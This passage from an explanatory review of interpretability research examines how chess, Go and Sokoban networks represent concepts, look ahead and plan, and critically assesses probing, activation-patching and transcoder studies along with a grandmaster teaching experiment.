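One type of probe was 70 to 85 per cent accurate in layers 2 to 5 of the network's 18, but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15, where guessing would give 50. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift toward "alien" representations, and as a tension between playing well and using human concepts.

The fall in accuracy is plausible, because McGrath and colleagues saw something similar for several concepts in AlphaZero. The high accuracy in the early layers is less impressive than it looks. Those layers have done little processing of the board, so themes such as pawn advances may be fairly easy to read from them, and Lomasov and colleagues describe no probe on the raw board or on an untrained network for comparison.

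A concept can also disappear in the last layers simply because the network has already used it. Those layers have to produce a judgement about a move, and once that judgement takes a knight's strong position into account, the network doesn't have to represent the position separately. A human player who has settled on a move may also stop thinking about the knight. The study also can't establish a trade-off between strength and human concepts, because it compares layers of one network rather than weaker and stronger networks.

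AlphaZero's training gives a little evidence on that second comparison. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network as it improved, and then harder. But AlphaZero came to play better than Stockfish 8, so it may simply have learned to judge threats more accurately than Stockfish's formula does. The researchers also extracted patterns from AlphaZero's later layers without using human labels, and most of these patterns are still unexplained. Those layers could contain ideas that people lack, but a probe for a human concept can't find them.

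### A search for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero's choice of moves instead of starting from a list of human concepts. They collected positions where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The stronger version's choices in these positions probably reflect something it learned late in training.

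For each position, the search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero chose and worse lines that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected one. The method looks for a direction v, with as few non-zero weights as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

At every move, a weighted sum of activations must be at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected one. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies this inequality, so a working version must also require a minimum gap. Reversing the inequality finds things that the chosen line avoids, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off a move or two later, which makes it less likely that a set of weights will fit by accident.

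Many of the directions still represented familiar concepts or worked in only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. Their *teachability* test used an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, they chose the latest copy that agreed with the full-strength network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the example positions. They trained this student to match the stronger network's move probabilities on some of the examples, then tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

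Students trained on examples of a concept learned those positions faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, which suggests that the examples were good teaching material in general and didn't only convey one idea.

The second filter tested for *novelty*. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from activation patterns that occur in grandmaster games, and again from patterns that occur in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately at every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

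The researchers had some reason to expect novel concepts. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from grandmaster games spanned 7,857, although the raw boards were about equally varied. But a direction that is rare in a sample of human games may still represent an idea that people have had. The researchers say the concepts they found often combine known ideas in unfamiliar ways.

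In one example, a grandmaster chose the natural move, which brings a bishop to a good square at once. AlphaZero first puts the bishop further up the board, where Black is tempted to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the same good square. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn has advanced, because the black king is then weak, but is losing if the pawn has not moved.

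Provoking a pawn in this way is an old trick, and the grandmaster understood its purpose after reading AlphaZero's analysis. Schut and colleagues think the queen sacrifice that it makes possible may be new. They found it hard to say exactly what this position has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept, and they describe their verbal summaries as incomplete.

### Four grandmasters

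To find out whether people could learn these concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. According to the 2023 preprint, three were rated between 2700 and 2800 and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. Each received three or four concepts, mostly different from the other players', with four puzzles for each concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random, never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

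| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, and the share of correct answers on these puzzles nearly doubled. But they did better on only eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If results were equally likely to rise or fall on each of the ten concepts where they changed, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

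Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The average comes from 13 whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight gains, three ties and two losses. Any such set of changes has a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. The gain may well still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

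The study also had no control group. Players might have done better the second time because they were used to the puzzles, or because the second set was easier, which is quite possible with only four puzzles for each concept. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they might also have started looking for strange, quiet moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility but argue that players of this level already look for unusual ideas. That's reasonable, but the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that a general hint could still have helped.

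The grandmasters had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines from randomly chosen positions, although the student networks did have this control. So we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned from the selected concepts or from watching a stronger player. Only learning from the concepts would show that the search for them was useful.

The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the last stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Before any teaching, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space while behind in material, but he rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for a larger study. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the result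 shows such teaching is possible at the highest human level, but the data only make this likely.

### Go players after AlphaGo, and imitation

Professional Go players provide a much larger sample, although their exposure to AI was not a planned experiment. A program that plays far better than people can estimate how much worse a human move is than its own. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) calls this difference the Human-AI Gap and reports that Go players adapted to AI after AlphaGo. A human-level program couldn't provide this measure, because it might not detect an improvement.

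*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that were new to the recorded games, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions. The proposed explanation is that AI encouraged players to leave traditional strategies and explore.

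The timing supports an effect of AI, but other things changed in those years too, and every professional could follow the new programs, so there is no unexposed group to compare with. Novelty is also hard to interpret, because a move that is new in the records of human games may have come from a program that the player studied at home. The measure of quality doesn't separate these cases, since a copied move scores as well as one the player worked out.

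The grandmasters' puzzles are somewhat better evidence of understanding, because the players had to apply an idea to positions they hadn't seen and couldn't rely on remembered moves. But they could still have succeeded by picking up AlphaZero's habits, such as moving pieces across the whole board or giving less weight to material, without knowing when those habits work.

This is like the difference between a driver who brakes where a champion brakes and one who compares the stopping distance with the distance left. Both stop in the right place on a dry road, but only the second would know to brake earlier in the rain. Researchers could test chess players for this difference by showing them pairs of positions that are identical except for the pawn that decides whether the queen sacrifice works. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen would have no reason to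 treat the two positions differently.

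## Look-ahead inside chess networks

Researchers can test a network, as they can a person, with pairs of positions that differ in one decisive detail. With a network, they can also copy activations from one position into the other, a method called *activation patching*. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6 with check, and Black has to take it with a pawn. White then slides a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate along the file the pawn just left. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move. Patching can help test whether a network that picks the knight move in a single pass also represents the rook on h4.

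Erik Jenner and colleagues studied this question in Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They examined only the part that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It has a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the lists for those moves' squares.

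### Patching one square

The experiment has three runs. First, the researchers run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move. Then they change one detail so that the sacrifice no longer works, run the network on the altered board and store every activation. In this puzzle they changed h6, where a pawn, for example, would block the rook's path to the king. Finally, they run the network on the original board again, but replace one square's 768 activations at one layer with the stored ones. If the knight move becomes less likely, that square held information the network needed at that layer.

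They measure the change in *log odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent, or 90 per cent to 58 per cent.

Because the square h4 looks the same on both boards, its activations can differ between the two runs only if earlier layers have brought information there from elsewhere. Patching h4 therefore tests whether that information affects the choice of the knight move.

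Jenner and colleagues needed positions that can't be solved on a quick impression. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a known best line of at least three moves. (A "move" here is one player's turn, so the first player makes the first and third moves.) They discarded a puzzle if a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's moves in that line more than a 10 per cent chance. They kept the rest only if the full network gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the tiny one gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was forced. This left 22,500 puzzles.

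The researchers also used the tiny network to choose the alterations. From a few hundred candidates for each puzzle, they picked one that changed the full network's choice but hardly affected the tiny network's. This focuses the experiment on what the full network computes and the tiny one doesn't.

The selection makes look-ahead easier to find but limits the results to sharp, forced positions. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, up from 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17 per cent of selected puzzles.

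### How a future move affects the present one

In the early layers, patching the altered square did the most damage, since that was the only place where the two boards differed. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most. Around layers 10 and 11, however, the most important square was where the third move lands. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while patching the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

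The network needs this information on g6 to score the knight move. A transformer moves information between squares through *attention heads*, each of which computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much each square takes in from every other. Of the network's 360 heads, patching one in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

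Jenner and colleagues set that single weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, and zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network can't depend on this head alone.

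Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, and the researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Rook heads could carry the effects of a future rook on h4 to the squares it would attack. To test this, Jenner and colleagues stopped information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in heads that matched the piece making that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles in this test. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. General damage to the network would have shown up in those controls too, so this is good evidence that the network uses the consequences of a move it hasn't yet played.

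They also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g))

where h(y) is the list of activations for y, h(g) is the list for the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned tables that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess. After layer 12, the guess was right in 92 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92 per cent applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have one clear line. Where the opponent has several good replies, there is no single third move to predict.

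### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the pattern 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, as in the knight sacrifice. In 123, all three land on different squares.

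The importance of the fifth move's square ranged from high to almost none, depending on the pattern. It was highest in 11223, where the opponent captures on the third move's landing square and the player then moves elsewhere, and lowest in 11233, where the player's fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The first three moves showed the same ordering, which suggests that the network uses one mechanism at different distances. The ordering was less clear for the seventh move, and some patterns, such as 12334, did not fit it.

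Cruz writes in the abstract that the network looks ahead up to seven moves, but the evidence for the seventh is weak. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than the same probe on an untrained network. Cruz places the seventh move near the network's limit.

The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified in layer 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer mattered more when it didn't.

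Jenner and colleagues had followed one line in each puzzle. To look for more than one, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves at least a 30 per cent chance and gave a high probability to a particular continuation of each line. Only 609 puzzles qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely.

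Cruz's conclusion that the network considers several lines is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the network compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to 100 per cent, so anything that weakens one of two favourites will tend to raise the other's probability. The head in layer 12 also seemed to process the two lines independently, with little information passing between them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

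### Transcoders and sparse attention

Patching shows which squares matter, but not what the information on them represents. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues tried to identify that information in a newer Leela network, which has 1,024 activations per square. In each layer, attention moves information between squares, and then a small network processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a simpler replacement for each of these two parts.

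The stand-in for the per-square part is a *transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that researchers used on robot models, rebuilds a set of activations from sparse features. A transcoder instead predicts a layer's output from its input:

z = Top-K(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the input for one square and z is a list of 16,384 features. Top-K keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero, so the predicted output ŷ is a sum of at most 30 fixed directions, plus a constant. A person can try to name each direction by looking at the squares where its feature is active.

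*Low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, does a similar job for attention. An ordinary head carries many numbers from square to square, while a Lorsa feature carries only one. Its activation on square i is

z(i) = A(i,1) · (w · x(1)) + … + A(i,64) · (w · x(64))

The vector w maps the activations x(j) of each square j to one number, and A(i,j) sets how much of that number square i receives. Because each square contributes a separate term, a reader can see which squares an activation came from. If a feature is active on h7 and nearly all of its activation comes from a bishop on d3, the feature probably relates to what that bishop attacks.

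Lin and colleagues trained these stand-ins on 12.5 million positions (800 million squares) from human games on Lichess. Together, the 30 stand-ins have nearly half a million features. Each stand-in can have up to 30 features active on each of the 64 squares, so up to 57,600 can be active in any one position.

The stand-ins are imperfect, and they are least accurate for attention in the middle layers. In every layer, their average error was less than 0.3 times the size of the true output, and they explained more than 60 per cent of the variance. Some layers may therefore do much that the named features don't capture.

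### How well the names fit

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activations looked, without knowing the feature's type. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's ordinary neurons 2.05. The Lorsa score may be too low, because the players couldn't see which squares the activations came from. The players also scored complexity, and no type averaged more than 2.54, so many of the features they could recognise were probably fairly simple.

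People can judge a feature consistent and still give it the wrong name, so Lin and colleagues wrote a checkable rule for each of 21 features. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule. *Recall* is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active.

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square where the network's preferred move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
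| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the network's preferred move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The feature for starting squares is active on less than 2% of the squares that fit its name, so it can't be a general marker for the piece about to move. It may respond only to certain pieces or situations. Lin and colleagues attribute many such cases to *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features each cover part of what people would regard as one concept. Someone predicting the network's move could trust this feature fairly well when it is active but conclude almost nothing when it is inactive.

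High precision also means more for some rules than for others. A feature that was active on random squares would reach 50 per cent precision for the rule about squares of the same colour as the king's, since half the board fits it, but less than 2 per cent for the rule about the one square where a move starts. Lin and colleagues picked the 21 features as examples, so these scores are weak evidence of how many of the other features have clear meanings.

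### A missed mate in one

To explain a single move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a *reasoning pathway*. They remove each active feature's contribution from the real network, one at a time, and measure how much the move's probability changes. In their main case study, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects. They then removed each of these again and drew an arrow from it to each later one whose activation changed by more than 10%.

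For the knight sacrifice on g6, the pathway contains a feature for the black pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack from h4. An attention feature in layer 14 carries information about that attack back to g6. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues' findings, although the network is different and the parts of the pathway are now labelled.

The main case study is a position in which the network misses a checkmate in one move. White can give mate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network assigns this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. Its top choice is a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8 per cent, and it assigns 26.1 per cent to a queen capture on d7. Such mistakes are rare, as the network solved 99.6 per cent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

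The network contains the information that supports the checkmate. Three attention features represent the bishop on d3 controlling h7, and cutting that link lowers the probability of the mate to 23.4 per cent. Another feature marks squares that a black rook on f7 defends. It is correctly active on g7 but not on h7, because a black knight on g7 blocks the rook. Copying the activation to h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn there, lowers the probability of the mate to 9.3 per cent.

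They traced the hesitation to White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Without the pawn, the network gives the mate 91.7 per cent. With the pawn on the board but the feature that detects it removed, the network gives the mate 90.6 per cent. The pawn protects White's queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature weakens a later feature that tends to be stronger when a queen facing an exchange is protected, and moves a feature for enemy checks from g2 to g7. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalues its defensive position and so favours cautious moves.

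The interventions support the first step of this explanation much better than the rest. The pawn clearly matters, but switching off the feature that detects it is almost the same as taking it off the board, so these two results are nearly the same evidence. Strongly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, out of the 62 that the pawn feature accounts for. Copying the feature for enemy checks to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

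Under this explanation, the network favours queen moves once the queen seems unprotected, so the queen capture on d7 should also become more likely. Instead, its probability fell from 26.1 to 0.3 per cent. Most of the pawn's effect probably comes through features that the explanation leaves out.

The case study partly passes the control test, because several interventions changed the move in the direction the feature names suggested. It does not yet pass the test of revealing failures in advance, because Lin and colleagues explained a mistake they already knew about. They could attempt this test by composing new positions in which a pawn protects the queen and a mate in one is available, then checking whether the network makes the same mistake.

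### Tactical features and the skill dial

Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on a different kind of chess network, Maia-3, which uses their Chessformer design but predicts what a person of a given rating would play. Its largest version predicts the actual move 57.1 per cent of the time. The transcoder covers the per-square parts of two middle layers and has 8,192 features. Many of the features respond to forks, in which one piece attacks two others, or to pins, in which a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. These features are most active on the squares involved, which helps people recognise them.

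The reconstruction error was 1.6 per cent, but the task was easier than Lin and colleagues' because it left out attention. The features were probably also less sparse. Monroe and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.90, and if that is the share of inactive features, hundreds are active on each square instead of 30. They annotated the first 20 features from each layer rather than picking the best ones, so the sample is fairer. But they named features from the positions that activate them most, not from interventions, and they call their interpretability results preliminary.

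Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can raise its playing level without changing any weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to find out which layers matter at each level. The version he studied has 23 million weights and eight layers of 16 heads. He removed each head in turn, measured the change in a move's score, and averaged the layer numbers, weighted by those changes:

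centre = (sum of layer × effect) / (sum of effects)

A higher centre means deeper heads have more influence on the move. The table shows how far the centre moved as the rating input rose from 700 to 2500. Each fork attacks the king and queen together.

| Move | Shift toward deeper layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork | 0.88 layers |
| Bishop fork | 0.55 |
| Rook fork | 0.52 |
| Pawn fork | 0.52 |
| Best alternative to the fork | 0.22 to 0.29 |
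| Blunder that leaves a piece to be captured | 0.21 to 0.32 |

For all four kinds of fork, the centre moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating. Confidence can't explain this, because the centre also moved deeper for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose. For knight forks, one head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while two deeper heads grew to account for 30 per cent of the total. One of them seems to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them.

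A deeper layer does not mean a longer plan, although Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. If longer calculations needed deeper layers, mates in three should have shifted more than mates in one. Mates in three shifted 0.12 layers more than the best other move in the same position, and mates in one shifted 0.15 layers more, which is too close to tell apart. The knight fork had a much larger extra shift of 0.51 layers, although it is a single move with an obvious follow-up. Higher skill settings in Maia-3 therefore seem to use more specialised pattern detectors. Leela might work differently, because its training rewards matching a search rather than imitating people.

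### Search, look-ahead or patterns

Leela was trained using search, which gives some reason to expect search inside the network. Cruz found traces of two lines of play at once. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of their network's top two moves and found that the two moves shared only about 13 features on average, which they interpret as parallel reasoning. Their network also solved 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles, whose full lines run to nine moves counting both sides.

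But a search also has to find the opponent's best reply and abandon lines that the reply refutes. None of these studies has shown a network doing that. Probes could read the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own. This is weak evidence against search, because the researchers had mostly chosen puzzles with forced replies. The separate features for each move also have a simpler explanation, because the network scores every move from its start and end squares. And a network can find the first move of a mate in five without working out the last move.

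The patterns reading has more support than it may seem to. A network could have learned that a knight sacrifice beside the king tends to work when a pawn must recapture and a rook can reach the opened file. That pattern also involves h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it just as it would disrupt look-ahead. Patterns would also explain why the results depend so much on who captures where, and why one head matters more for checkmates. Cruz composed simple positions with two different mates in two, which the puzzle collection does not include, and the network sometimes chose neither mate.

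Yet a fixed set of whole patterns doesn't explain the piece-movement heads well. Blocking the rook heads matters when the future move is a rook move, whichever square the rook is going to. The network seems to combine general knowledge of how pieces move with the particular square of a future move, and to use similar machinery for the third and fifth moves. This is look-ahead in a useful sense, even if the network learned each component as a pattern. The evidence is good for the third move in forced tactical lines, moderate for the fifth and weak beyond that. These experiments provide almost no evidence about quiet positions, where much of chess strategy lies.

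Even when a network looks ahead, the look-ahead may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* claims in its subtitle that "learned priors", roughly the network's habitual preferences among moves, override look-ahead in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The missed mate in one is at least compatible with this claim, since features that support the mate were active but the network still ranked another move higher.

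A more direct test would be to give a network extra computing time and see whether it finds better moves by extending the lines of play it considers. Researchers can't run this test on Leela, because each pass has a fixed number of layers, but they can run it on recurrent networks, such as those trained to solve Sokoban puzzles.

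## How a trained network plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player finishes the level by getting every box onto a target square.

The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away. Other mistakes are harder to spot, such as pushing a box into a corridor and cutting the player off from another box, which may not matter until twenty moves later. Sokoban is therefore a good test of long-horizon planning, although it has no opponent and hides nothing from the player.

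Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid. The training was *model-free*, meaning that the network, unlike AlphaZero and MuZero, had no program to predict the result of a move. It only received a picture of the board and returned a probability for each move. In training it earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. After a billion steps it solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest of three sets, while three networks with planning built into their design solved 56 to 84 per cent.

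### Three layers, three times per move

The network has three layers, and each layer's hidden state consists of 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. Together, the layers have 96 channels, or 9,600 numbers.

Layers update these numbers with *kernels*. A kernel is a table of weights, here three by three, used to compute a square's new number from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. The layer applies the same kernel to every square. For example, if the only non-zero weight is a 1 in the middle of the left column, each square takes the number of its left neighbour, so the whole pattern shifts one square to the right.

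For each square and channel, the layer uses its kernels to compute four numbers, i, j, f and o, and then updates a memory c and the hidden state h:

c ← f · c + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

The number f sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, i and j together set what the layer adds to it, and o sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives and with which sign.

The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, making nine layers of computation in total. Each run is called a *tick*. Because a kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, a signal can travel at most nine squares through the kernels between moves, but a separate pathway broadcasts averages and maxima over the whole board. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so this network, unlike Leela, can continue an unfinished computation.

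### Pauses before acting

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaved like a planner. A planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, and after training with four boxes, the network lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance on levels with seven. A smaller version with one layer and one tick lost 18.5 per cent. A planner should also do better with more time. When the researchers made the network wait up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve with the extra time.

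Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR.AI studied these *thinking steps* more closely in their own copy of the network, which has 1.29 million weights. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they found that six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. On levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes that make a level unsolvable.

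The network also takes extra time on its own. The agent sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Most of these loops begin within the first five steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed its original path for 30 moves or more. The loops therefore matter mostly because they give the network time to think.

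Taufeeque and colleagues reached the same conclusion after retraining the agent with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent did nothing instead of walking in loops, while the total number of steps spent stayed about the same. Some loops remained in every experiment, and the researchers think a small share of them are accidental.

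### Reading the routes and changing them

Extra time could help without any planning, for example by letting the hidden state settle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside a separately trained network of the same design, which played on 8 by 8 boards.

They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each has five possible values: the four directions and "never". A probe's only input is the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square, so it needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The correct answers come from how the agent plays the rest of the level.

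Most squares never see a box, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They averaged the score over the five answers, so that rare directions count as much as "never". *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's own summary of the work, reports scores above 0.8 for the agent and 0.86 for the boxes in every layer. Probes on the raw board scored 0.2 and 0.25. That baseline is easy to beat, because the input to those probes is one square or its immediate neighbours, which doesn't show where the targets are.

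When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues drew them after every tick and saw several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, an early route that would have left a box blocking the agent's way in a corridor was replaced by a longer route over the next ticks. In another, two routes ended at the same target until one of them switched to a free one. When the agent stood still for five steps at the start, the routes matched its later moves better with almost every tick.

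The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see. A route can also fade because the network has learned a rule against pushing boxes into corridors, even if it doesn't evaluate the route's consequences. The pictures are consistent with planning, but the interventions are stronger evidence for it.

For those, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations on the short route and a movement direction to the activations at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

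| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Even random disturbance sent the agent the long way in about 30 per cent of cases, though the rate varied widely between random directions. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's directions worked about 20 times as often as random ones. The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and mirroring only 25 designs.

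Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, on standard levels of the highest difficulty. Changing the activations on a box's square sent the box in a particular new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases, and in at least one of the three possible new directions in 82.5 per cent. The same test for the agent's path succeeded much less often, in 7.1 and 20.7 per cent of cases. Once the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

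### Path channels

A probe combines many activations, so it can show that a plan is present without showing how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network from the 2024 study has a simpler code. Many single channels already have a meaning. If the "box right" channel is active on a square, a box on that square will go right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them:

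| Group | Channels | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave each square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The same for the agent |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions at once |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

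The 59 channels in the first three rows are the *path channels*. Some are short-term and cover roughly the next ten steps, while others are long-term and cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then its activation passes to the short-term channel.

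The network starts a route by activating path channels next to boxes and targets, using kernels that take the picture as input. *Plan extension kernels* then extend the route from these squares. In the "box right" channel, one kernel copies activation to the next square on the right, which extends a route forwards from a box, and another copies it to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation between the channels for different directions, so routes can turn but tend to continue straight.

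Walls and targets add negative values that stop a route from extending further. The extension kernels copy negative values as readily as positive ones, so negative values from a dead end also spread back along the route and erase it. When short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, they subtract from one another until only the strongest remains.

The network must then convert the finished box route into a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so a kernel copies the "box down" route into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent channels also add the agent's path to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the part of the route on the agent's current square, and the final layers turn it into a move.

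### A box, a wall and two routes

A small level shows how these stages combine. The wall runs to the right edge of the level. The floor above and to the left of the nine squares is open, so the agent can get behind the box.

| Box | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| C | wall | wall |
| D | E | target |

The box can go right, through A and B, but the wall then stops it from going down. It can also go down, through C and D, and then right, through E, to the target.

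The real kernels have many weights, so the following rule and its numbers are invented for illustration. Each push on a route has a strength between −1 and 1, and every update changes it as follows:

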